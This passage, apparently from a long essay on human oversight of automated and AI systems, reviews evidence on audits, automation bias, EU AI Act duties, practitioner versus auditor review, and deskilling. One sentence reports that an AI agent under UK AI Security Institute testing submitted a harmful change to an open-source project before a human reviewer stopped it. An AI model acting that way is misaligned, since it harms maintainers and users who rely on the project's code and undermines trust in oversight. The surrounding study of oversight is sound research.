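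Rae and Provan argue that organisations need to demonstrate safety, because otherwise they couldn't convince regulators, customers and others that they were doing enough, and so couldn't carry on their main business. The danger is that an organisation also convinces itself that it is doing enough. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. If the hospital takes a clean audit as proof that the clerk catches errors, it may let the software order treatment on more wards.

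In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examined 44 major accident reports for statements about what audits could have done differently. They identified nine types of failure in four groups. Some audits misjudged how serious a threat was, some did too little about known problems that were getting worse, and some left people confused about what the audit was for. In the fourth group, auditors concentrated on paperwork instead of critical hazards, or missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance, which the researchers call "failing silently".

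Every case in this study ended in an accident, so it could not include audits that prevented one. The study therefore can't show how often audits fail or whether organisations would be safer without them. Investigators also knew an accident had happened when they wrote that an auditor should have spotted the danger. The study does provide a list of things to look for when everyone is pleased with an audit.

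Hutchinson has also examined 327 corrective actions that followed audits, and discussed them on the podcast The Safety of Work. He found only a weak connection between the audits and physical improvements in safety. When asked whether audits improve the safety of work, he answered, "Possibly, but it depends." Hutchinson, Rae, Provan and Dekker often write together, so their papers aren't independent confirmation of one another.

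### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers a more direct test because researchers have counted deaths before and after hospitals adopted a safety procedure. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. The team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room, confirming details such as the patient's identity and whether she has had antibiotics.

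In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported results from using a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 of those hospitals.

| Outcome | Eight hospitals, before and after | Ontario, before and after |
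| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. A modest benefit is possible, but it was clearly nowhere near the halving of surgical deaths at the first eight hospitals.

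Perhaps many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but the researchers didn't watch any of them. At a children's hospital in Houston, Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations for which the records showed 100% compliance with the checks due before the incision. On average, the teams carried out four of the 13 checks, and no team carried out all of them.

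Suppose the full checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the first study, and the benefit is proportional to the number of checks a team performs. Teams that performed four of the 13 checks would cut deaths by about 14%, which is within the range of the Ontario results. This calculation is crude because some checks surely matter more than others and Houston's teams may not resemble Ontario's. But it shows that both studies could be right even if every hospital's paperwork was perfect.

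The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and its hospitals received help in introducing the checklist, so other improvements could have contributed. A later programme in South Carolina compared participating hospitals with others in the state. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the others. But hospitals chose whether to join, and those that stayed to the end may have been improving anyway. Without observers in the operating room, researchers can't tell whether a checklist doesn't work or teams aren't using it.

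### New York's hiring audits

New York City requires audits of the algorithms themselves. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law under which employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share it selects from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then works out

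impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a tool that selects 30% of women and 40% of men, an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though New York's law sets no pass mark. If ten women and ten men applied, the gap would be one person and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, the same difference in rates would almost never occur by chance. An audit of impact ratios doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that chose at random would probably do very well.

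In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, and the law covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it. City rules define this narrowly, covering, for example, a score that counts for more than any other criterion or overrules a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify, and an employer that gives a recruiter the final decision may conclude that it needs no audit, even if the recruiter gives that decision little attention. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell from a missing report whether an employer broke the law.

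Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office then examined the city department that enforces the law, and published their findings in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters did not reach the right place.

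A lack of complaints is poor evidence that a hiring tool is fair. Rejected candidates see only their own results, and many may not know that a tool was involved. The city's approach failed largely because it relied on individuals to report faults they could hardly see, whereas the comptroller's auditors found more by checking for problems themselves.

### Faults that no single case shows

The case for audits is strongest for faults like these. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score that automatically qualified someone for the programme, Black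 patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A doctor looking at one Black patient's score could not have seen this. The patient might have seemed sicker than the score implied, but any scoring system is wrong for some patients. The doctor would have had to compare many patients of both races to notice a pattern.

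An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm did what its developer had designed it to do would also have missed the bias, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and his colleagues found the bias because they also had data on how ill the patients were, and asked whether cost was the right thing to predict. Working with the manufacturer, they found that predicting a combination of health and cost instead would reduce the bias by 84%. Individual doctors, however careful, could not have made that correction for every patient at once.

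The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed much worse than Epic had reported. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, which tests a model on patients outside the data used to build it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, they measured the chance that the model would score a randomly chosen stay with sepsis above one without. They found a 63% chance, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from random guessing.

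At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Sepsis occurred in 843 of these, and the model missed another 1,709 cases. Nurses could have noticed the false alarms, since about seven out of eight flags were wrong, but the misses were harder to notice because nothing appeared on the screen. Only 7% of all patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time by their doctors, so the alerts rarely provided useful information that doctors had not already acted on. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a fair point about the threshold, but moving the threshold does not change the 63%, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

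Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into a case level and a system level. At the case level, which they call real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient before anyone acts on it. At the system level, people study results across many patients and retrain or redesign the system (systemic oversight), or enforce laws and contracts (compliance oversight). For instance, a safety officer might notice that the AI's performance is drifting, and a governance committee might then restrict it to certain groups of patients.

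The layers also have to exchange information. The radiologist may be the first to see an odd pattern of errors, but she needs to report it to someone who can check whether it extends beyond her own patients. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. Writing down who was responsible for what exposed the problem before anyone relied on the arrangement, so the paperwork was useful even though it caught no errors itself.

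Auditors can also have more freedom than practitioners. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who thought a sepsis alert was wrong, said she could face discipline for overriding it. An outside auditor could have reported that the model ignored leukemia without risking a job at the hospital. That freedom depends on who pays the auditor and who controls the report. New York's law bars auditors with a direct financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. In Britain, Burch's *The NHS is fundamentally dishonest* cites a Sunday Times report that NHS England suppressed damaging findings from national clinical audits that it funds. New York's state comptroller had no such conflict, and its auditors published results that embarrassed a city department.

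### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains duties at both levels, including record-keeping and technical documentation, but its rules on human oversight mostly concern the individual overseer. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

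In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, laws that contain safeguards, and explicit consent. Having an employee approve each decision may not satisfy the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply fully with the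 AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty on automation bias. An investigator can't establish bias from one decision, since a careful reviewer sometimes accepts a wrong answer too. Across many decisions, the investigator would need to know which answers were right, and in hiring or law people may disagree about that. Re-running the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look for signs of inattention in the timing of reviewers' decisions. This is better than counting approvals, but reviewers who know their timing will be examined can wait before they approve.

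Article 6 has a weakness similar to the one in New York. A provider may decide for itself that a system in a sensitive field isn't high-risk if, for instance, the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may follow such a system anyway because of automation bias. The provider would then have avoided Article 14, which addresses automation bias, by wrongly assuming that the bias wouldn't affect its customers.

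Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a broader objection in 2022 after surveying 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore give the public a false sense of security and can make faulty algorithms look legitimate, which makes it easier for governments to adopt them. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

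In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein similarly describes oversight rules as a tool managers use to distribute accountability and liability. He adds that studies consistently show that human oversight doesn't improve performance. That goes too far, since the participants in the heart-sound experiment did better than the AI once it had begun to fail. But Green's argument holds even if oversight helps somewhat, as long as officials approve a system they would otherwise have rejected because they expect a reviewer to catch more of its errors than she does.

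Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the government agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then have a say. This would have stopped a hospital from counting the clerk as a safeguard until somebody had measured how many errors she caught. Agencies would also have to produce a new document, and Power's argument applies to that document as much as to any other. The effectiveness of the requirement would depend largely on whether the agency had to test its own reviewers or could cite a study of other reviewers.

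Laux and Ruschemeier think the AI Act is unlikely to change soon, so they propose using the technical standards that will fill in its details. The standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including automation bias and the opposite tendency to distrust good advice. Providers and deployers would then have to keep up as the evidence changes. This would also address a mismatch in the Act, which requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias although deployers control many of its causes, such as workload. They suggest that organisations should ideally test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but because that would be costly, they offer a checklist of causes and remedies as an alternative. The surgical evidence suggests that regulators should then watch people using the checklist.

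Passi and Singh want deployers to secure their audit rights before they adopt an agent. Contracts should guarantee access to the relevant logs and allow independent assessment. Deployers should also define in advance what counts as an incident, and include cases like the fruit flies, where the answer was right but the method was wrong. They should decide who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or order it to repeat the work, and give those people time to do so. Passi and Singh also suggest that developers let users click on part of an answer to see the steps that led to it, so that an auditor would not have to read most of a 7,230-word log.

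Auditors can look beyond the paperwork. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how many seeded errors they catch, and whether they could change the outcome when they disagreed with the system. An auditor who asked about the last of these at Beebe's hospital would have learned that she had noticed the problem with the alert but had to draw the blood anyway.

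## What people who do the work notice about the machine

Melissa Beebe doubted the sepsis alert because of her patient's leukemia, which was presumably in the chart, so a doctor who audited the alert months later could have had the same doubt. Adam Hart's doubt came from a catheter he saw at the bedside. Both nurses were doing the work, but they had different advantages over an outsider, and a hospital can sometimes give an outsider one without the other.

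### What practitioners have that others lack

Hart had information that the system lacked, but this kind of advantage is often temporary. Once a hospital realises that dialysis catheters matter, it can record them in a form that the software can use and the clerk can see. Practitioners keep the advantage only for facts that nobody has thought to record.

Some knowledge is hard to write down even when people try. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published a study of nurses who cared for premature babies and could often tell that a baby had an infection before tests showed it. The nurses attributed this to intuition, but when the researchers took them through particular cases step by step, they named specific signs, some of which did not appear in the medical literature of the time. The nurses could put at least part of what they knew into words, but they needed somebody to question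 them about it.

Situation awareness goes out of date within hours, so it can't be stored for later use. A nurse who has looked after a patient since seven in the morning can tell whether an alert at eleven describes a change. A clerk reviewing the same alert would have to reconstruct those four hours from the chart, and then do it again for the next alert.

Practitioners may also see the consequences of a mistake early. If fluid is building up in a patient's lungs, the nurse caring for him can hear it in his breathing. But this depends on the kind of work. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether he would have come back to court.

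Authority to act comes from the employer, and doing the work doesn't guarantee it. Hart could refuse an order, at some risk to himself, but Beebe needed a doctor's approval to override the alert. A hospital could just as easily give that authority to the clerk, who could then stop alerts about patients she had never seen.

### Work as written and work as done

Written procedures usually describe one task at a time, with the equipment working and everyone available. On a real ward, a nurse has several patients, a scanner with a flat battery and a doctor who isn't answering. Hollnagel and Dekker describe this gap as the difference between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Trade unions sometimes exploit it by "working to rule", in which staff slow the service down by following every written rule exactly.

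An auditor who knows only the procedure can mistake sensible adjustments for violations, and can also miss dangerous adjustments because the records look right. In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues described how nurses at five hospitals used a system that required them to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving a drug. When the wristband was difficult to scan, some nurses scanned copies of the barcode stuck to carts and doorjambs or hung from their belts. The log then showed a successful scan of the patient, although the nurse might have been in the corridor.

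Anyone who worked on those wards would have known about the copies. But the staff had also created the danger, and their workaround hid the original problem from the people who could have fixed the wristbands. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson observed the same habit among nurses at nine hospitals. In the great majority of cases, nurses who ran into a problem such as missing supplies solved it for their current patient and did nothing to stop it from happening again. They were busy, and a nurse who solves problems without bothering anyone looks competent. If nurses treat a bad algorithm the same way, its developer may never hear about it.

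Some organisations try to use what front-line staff know by letting them make some of the decisions. In the 1980s, researchers studied US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with surprisingly few accidents. They reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if they saw a danger. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later made "deference to expertise" one of their principles for high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with few disasters. Under this principle, whoever knows most about an unexpected problem decides what to do, whatever their rank.

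The person who knows most isn't always the practitioner. Hart knew most about whether his patient could tolerate fluids, but someone who had studied thousands of alerts would know more about where to set the threshold. Nigam Shah's advice to believe the nurse is therefore a good rule for treating the patient but a poor one for setting the threshold. The principle also offers little help in recognising who knows most when two people are equally confident. Because the researchers chose organisations with good safety records, their work can't show that deference caused those records.

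### Keeping a hand in the task

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether people recover better from an automated system's failure if they have been making part of the decision themselves. Participants chose routes in a simulated driving task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The program's role ranged from none to making every decision. In between, it gave advice, needed the person's agreement before acting, or acted unless the person vetoed it. Then the program failed, and all the participants had to decide alone.

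After the automation failed, people were slower to decide in the conditions where their situation awareness had been low, and awareness suffered less when they had kept more control. Under automation they had still taken in the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant for their route. Endsley and Kiris thought the likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving it. A clerk who reads every word on her screen could have the same problem. However, the failure in this experiment was obvious, so the results are about taking over from a machine and don't show who would notice a wrong answer.

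Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, argue that humans are poorly suited to accepting or rejecting another controller's actions, which is all a detached reviewer does. They had 30 students remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre, using ten levels of automation that ranged from fully manual to fully automated. Students removed the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, and did worse when the computer also helped choose the strategy. But more participation was not always better, because students missed the most boxes when they had no help at all.

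Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a longer paper on this research, reports that letting the computer carry out the actions in a task helped only while the computer worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out those actions themselves recovered less well.

Keeping part of a task may even help people with a different task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked, monitored and attacked targets in a simulation. They responded faster in the monitoring task when they kept the final decision to fire than when the computer handled the whole attack, which suggests that manual work doesn't always draw attention away from monitoring.

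*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examined both how well people take over from an automated aid and how well they notice its errors. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some worked without help, and the others had one of three aids. The first diagnosed faults and left the repair to the student, the second also listed the repair steps, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student approved it. Only the third caused trouble when students had to return to manual control. But automation bias, the tendency to trust an aid without checking it properly, appeared with all three, including the one that left the repair to the student.

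This is some evidence against the practitioner claim, since doing part of the work kept the students able to take over but did not protect them from a wrong diagnosis. That may be because the aid made every diagnosis before the students began their own work. Similarly, a nurse who sets up fluids after accepting a sepsis alert has taken part in the treatment but hasn't checked the diagnosis. If this explanation is right, people need to take part in the work where the machine is likely to make mistakes.

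People doing the work sometimes follow an automated aid despite first-hand evidence that it is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. When the decision aid was wrong, many pilots followed it although they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something else was happening. They did worse than pilots with no aid.

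### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best field evidence in favor of practitioners comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's history in county records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from the home is high enough, the investigation is "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

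For a time, some of the family history reached the program as zeros, so it showed workers the wrong score for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and looked at what the workers had done. Among calls shown with the same score, workers investigated a different share when the score was wrong than when it was right, so they were not relying only on the score.

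| Calls that showed a score of 11 to 15 | Share investigated | Share of investigations that led to services for the family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score was too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| The score was correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column matters because it reflects the judgement of a social worker who had visited the family. Among families that should have been in the mandatory category, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the program had underestimated the risk of removal by more than 12 points.

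They were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all calls that the program marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. So they resisted some of the false alarms, and they may have had good reason to investigate some of the others. Below the top category, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones. It may be easier to notice a troubling history that the score missed than to notice that a high score is unfounded.

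De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could listen to the caller and look up the county's records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. Much of the workers' advantage therefore came from access to records and previous training. An employer could give both to a detached reviewer, but the reviewer would not have spoken to the caller.

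The study measured workers against the program's own corrected score, so it shows that they often made up for the fault, but not that they could beat the program when it worked. They don't seem to have discovered the fault, though De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the program had displayed the inputs behind each score. As with the biased cost predictions that Obermeyer's team uncovered, somebody had to compare many cases to see the pattern.

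Hotline workers may have corrected another problem. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that the program alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for the program's limits.

### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch usable

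Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, who were not treating these patients, followed its risk scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about anyone at high risk. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the arrangement in *Repairing Innovation* (2020).

The nurse's formal task was to pass on an alert so that the doctor could decide what to do, but this meant telling a busy doctor, who usually outranked her, about a patient whom the doctor had examined and she had not. Nurses learned to read the chart first so that they didn't call about something the doctor was already treating. They also learned when to call and how to put it. Elish and Watkins called this "repair work", because the new tool had disrupted the hospital's routines and the nurses were making them work again.

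Like the clerk, these nurses worked from a screen. They used their clinical experience to decide which alerts deserved a call, and the doctor could check that judgment at the bedside. The arrangement needed both nurses and doctors, so its success is hard to credit to embedded practitioners alone. Elish and Watkins studied how people made the tool work and did not measure how many of its errors those people caught.

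*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) generalizes from such cases, arguing that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among colleagues, developers and the people whom decisions affect. Banks worries that professionals will consult each other less when a machine gives them an answer that looks certain. The essay is theoretical and offers no measurements, but it suggests checking whether people still ask a colleague for a second opinion after the software arrives.

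### Developers who check and developers who skim

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 regular users of AI coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The users did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They listed files it must not delete, argued with it over a plan and split the job into pieces small enough to test. When explaining the task didn't work, one developer wrote the crucial lines and let the agent do the rest. Someone who only approves finished code can't prevent mistakes in this way.

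The developers rarely watched the agent while it ran. They took an unusually long run as a sign that something had gone wrong, and one found that restarting the agent worked better than correcting it midway. They varied a great deal in how they checked the finished code. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," said one, who needed to be able to explain the code to colleagues whose decisions depended on it.

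Others took shortcuts by assuming that the agent had followed its plan, skimming its summary of the changes or treating passing tests as proof that the code worked. Relying on tests would have missed every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me*, because those programs passed their tests. Some developers trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". This developer read the code carefully but lacked the knowledge to judge it, which fits the earlier finding that better programmers caught more of the silent defects.

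The interviews also suggest that a developer can stop being a hands-on practitioner without changing jobs. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size, because the agent had written the code. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett described the same change among pilots in a talk reported by the Volpe Center, a US transport research centre: "You get pushed further from the core work of flying the vehicle."

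Expertise in a subject does not make someone an embedded practitioner either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports a study in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases, which is closer to how an auditor chooses a sample.

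In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing submitted a harmful change to a real open-source project, and a human reviewer on the project stopped it. This one case shows that human review can work against a deliberate attack, but not how often it would.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that can identify aircraft and missiles and fire at them without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services use them. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training relied too much on rote drills. The Navy had several trained sailors help identify each radar contact, which they could do by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. Navy manuals warned them that the equipment might be wrong.

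In 2003 Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of these incidents, the system required a person to confirm the shot. The crews, who had become detached reviewers with a few seconds to decide, confirmed it based on a wrong identification.

The Navy's approach had failed in the opposite way in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had been warned of a possible attack that weekend. Their involvement gave them a vivid picture of the situation, and they seem to have interpreted the radar contact to fit it.

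The two disasters show that situation awareness can be wrong, and that people closely involved in the work may then reject correct information from the machine. But two disasters 15 years apart can't establish which approach is safer, especially since nobody knows how many mistakes each service's crews caught.

### Judges who override risk scores

Judges make false overrides every week, though less dramatic ones than the *Vincennes* crew's, which had terrible results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large US city where an algorithm advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. It predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges often override its advice, and they have information it lacks, such as signs of mental illness.

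The economists compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so lenient judges didn't look worse for being lenient. They could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved because cases reached judges more or less at random. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

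The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey about setting bail, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Information that the machine lacks therefore helps only people who can tell which of it matters.

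Seeing consequences firsthand could also mislead the judges. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail other low-risk defendants. Their decisions became harsher but not detectably more accurate.

These results are compatible with those in Allegheny County, though they look very different. The hotline workers saw scores that a fault had distorted, while the judges were second-guessing an algorithm that worked as its designers intended. Suppose a practitioner corrects 60% of a machine's wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct ones.

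| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors corrected per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs overridden | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 180 | 70 | 110 fewer errors |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 65 more errors |

The same person is a great help with the first machine but a liability with the second. If missing an error and overriding a correct output are equally serious, she does more good than harm only when more than one output in seven is wrong. If missing an error is much worse, as it may be when a child is in danger, she can be worth having even with a machine that makes far fewer errors.

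An organisation that wanted to let only the best judges override the algorithm would first have to identify them. Colleagues could hardly have picked them out by watching them in court, and years of experience would have been no guide. Identifying them took an analysis of the whole court's records, which is much closer to a formal audit than to working alongside someone.

### Loyalty, pressure and blame

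People who notice an error don't always report it. In a survey of US physicians published in 2010, 17% said they knew of a colleague who was impaired or incompetent, and about a third of them had not reported the most recent case. Most often, they said someone else was dealing with it. Others thought nothing would come of a report or feared retaliation. An outside auditor doesn't have to keep working with the people they report on. The survey was about colleagues, but reporting a flawed tool can also mean criticising the colleague who introduced it.

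Practitioners also have targets to meet, like the programmer who wants her agent to finish the job. Public pressure can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a competitive election for their seats, judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to jail high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra caution seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

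A recommendation can protect its user from blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail cases in which judges received algorithmic recommendations for some defendants but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear from a mistake if they could point to the algorithm.

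The person closest to an automated system can also end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish, who studied the Duke nurses, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The blame was partly fair because she had stopped watching the road, but the car, which she had not designed, gave her almost no warning.

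The British Post Office scandal is a clearer case. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, used accounting software that showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Many noticed the errors and protested, but the Post Office trusted the software and treated the shortfalls as evidence of theft. Kahn and colleagues put the number of wrongful prosecutions at 736. Other staff who see that happen have good reason to keep quiet about discrepancies they find.

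### The missing comparison

Few if any studies have given the same errors to people doing the work and to auditors, then counted what each group found. The Allegheny County fault is the closest example. Workers on the phones corrected many of its effects on the day of the call, when a correction could still help the child, but only a comparison of records revealed the fault itself. This case doesn't show which group would catch more errors in general.

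The answer would depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Suppose practitioners catch 60% of one-off errors, such as the wrong treatment for a particular patient, and 10% of systematic ones, such as a score that underestimates need for a whole group. Suppose also that auditors catch 5% of the one-off errors and 80% of the systematic ones.

| 100 errors in the test | Practitioners catch | Auditors catch |
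| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 one-off, 20 systematic | 50 | 20 |
| 20 one-off, 80 systematic | 20 | 65 |

These rates are invented, but the studies suggest the two groups differ in this direction. A fair test would have to report the two kinds of error separately, how long each group took, and how many correct outputs each group rejected.

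## How handing over the work wears away the skill to check it

The practitioners in the last example caught 60% of one-off errors, but that figure may fall as the machine takes over more of the work. Suppose Adam Hart's hospital let its software assess every patient for sepsis and asked nurses only to confirm the result. Hart would still work on the ward, but his task would resemble the clerk's. For a while he could catch mistakes using what he had learned from assessing patients himself, but the new job would not renew that knowledge. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators in 1983.

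Without practice, Hart's skill would fade (deskilling). A nurse who arrived after the software might never gain the skill, which Grover's *Neverskilling* treats as a separate problem. A refresher course might restore Hart's skill, but it would be little use to someone who had never learned it. Both nurses could also lose their sense of what a normal patient looks like if they examined only the patients the software flagged.

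### Colonoscopies with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured that share for 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

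In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared about three months before the installation with about three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system installed.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
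| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower after the software was introduced than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from anything else that changed that winter. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to age or sex. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent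 looking.

The last row of the table adds to the doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of about 8 percentage points from AI in 20 randomised trials. With the same skills and similar patients, the doctors should have reached about 36% when the software was on. They reached 25.3%, no better than they had done without it. Either they had become worse even with the software's help, or there was less to find in these patients.

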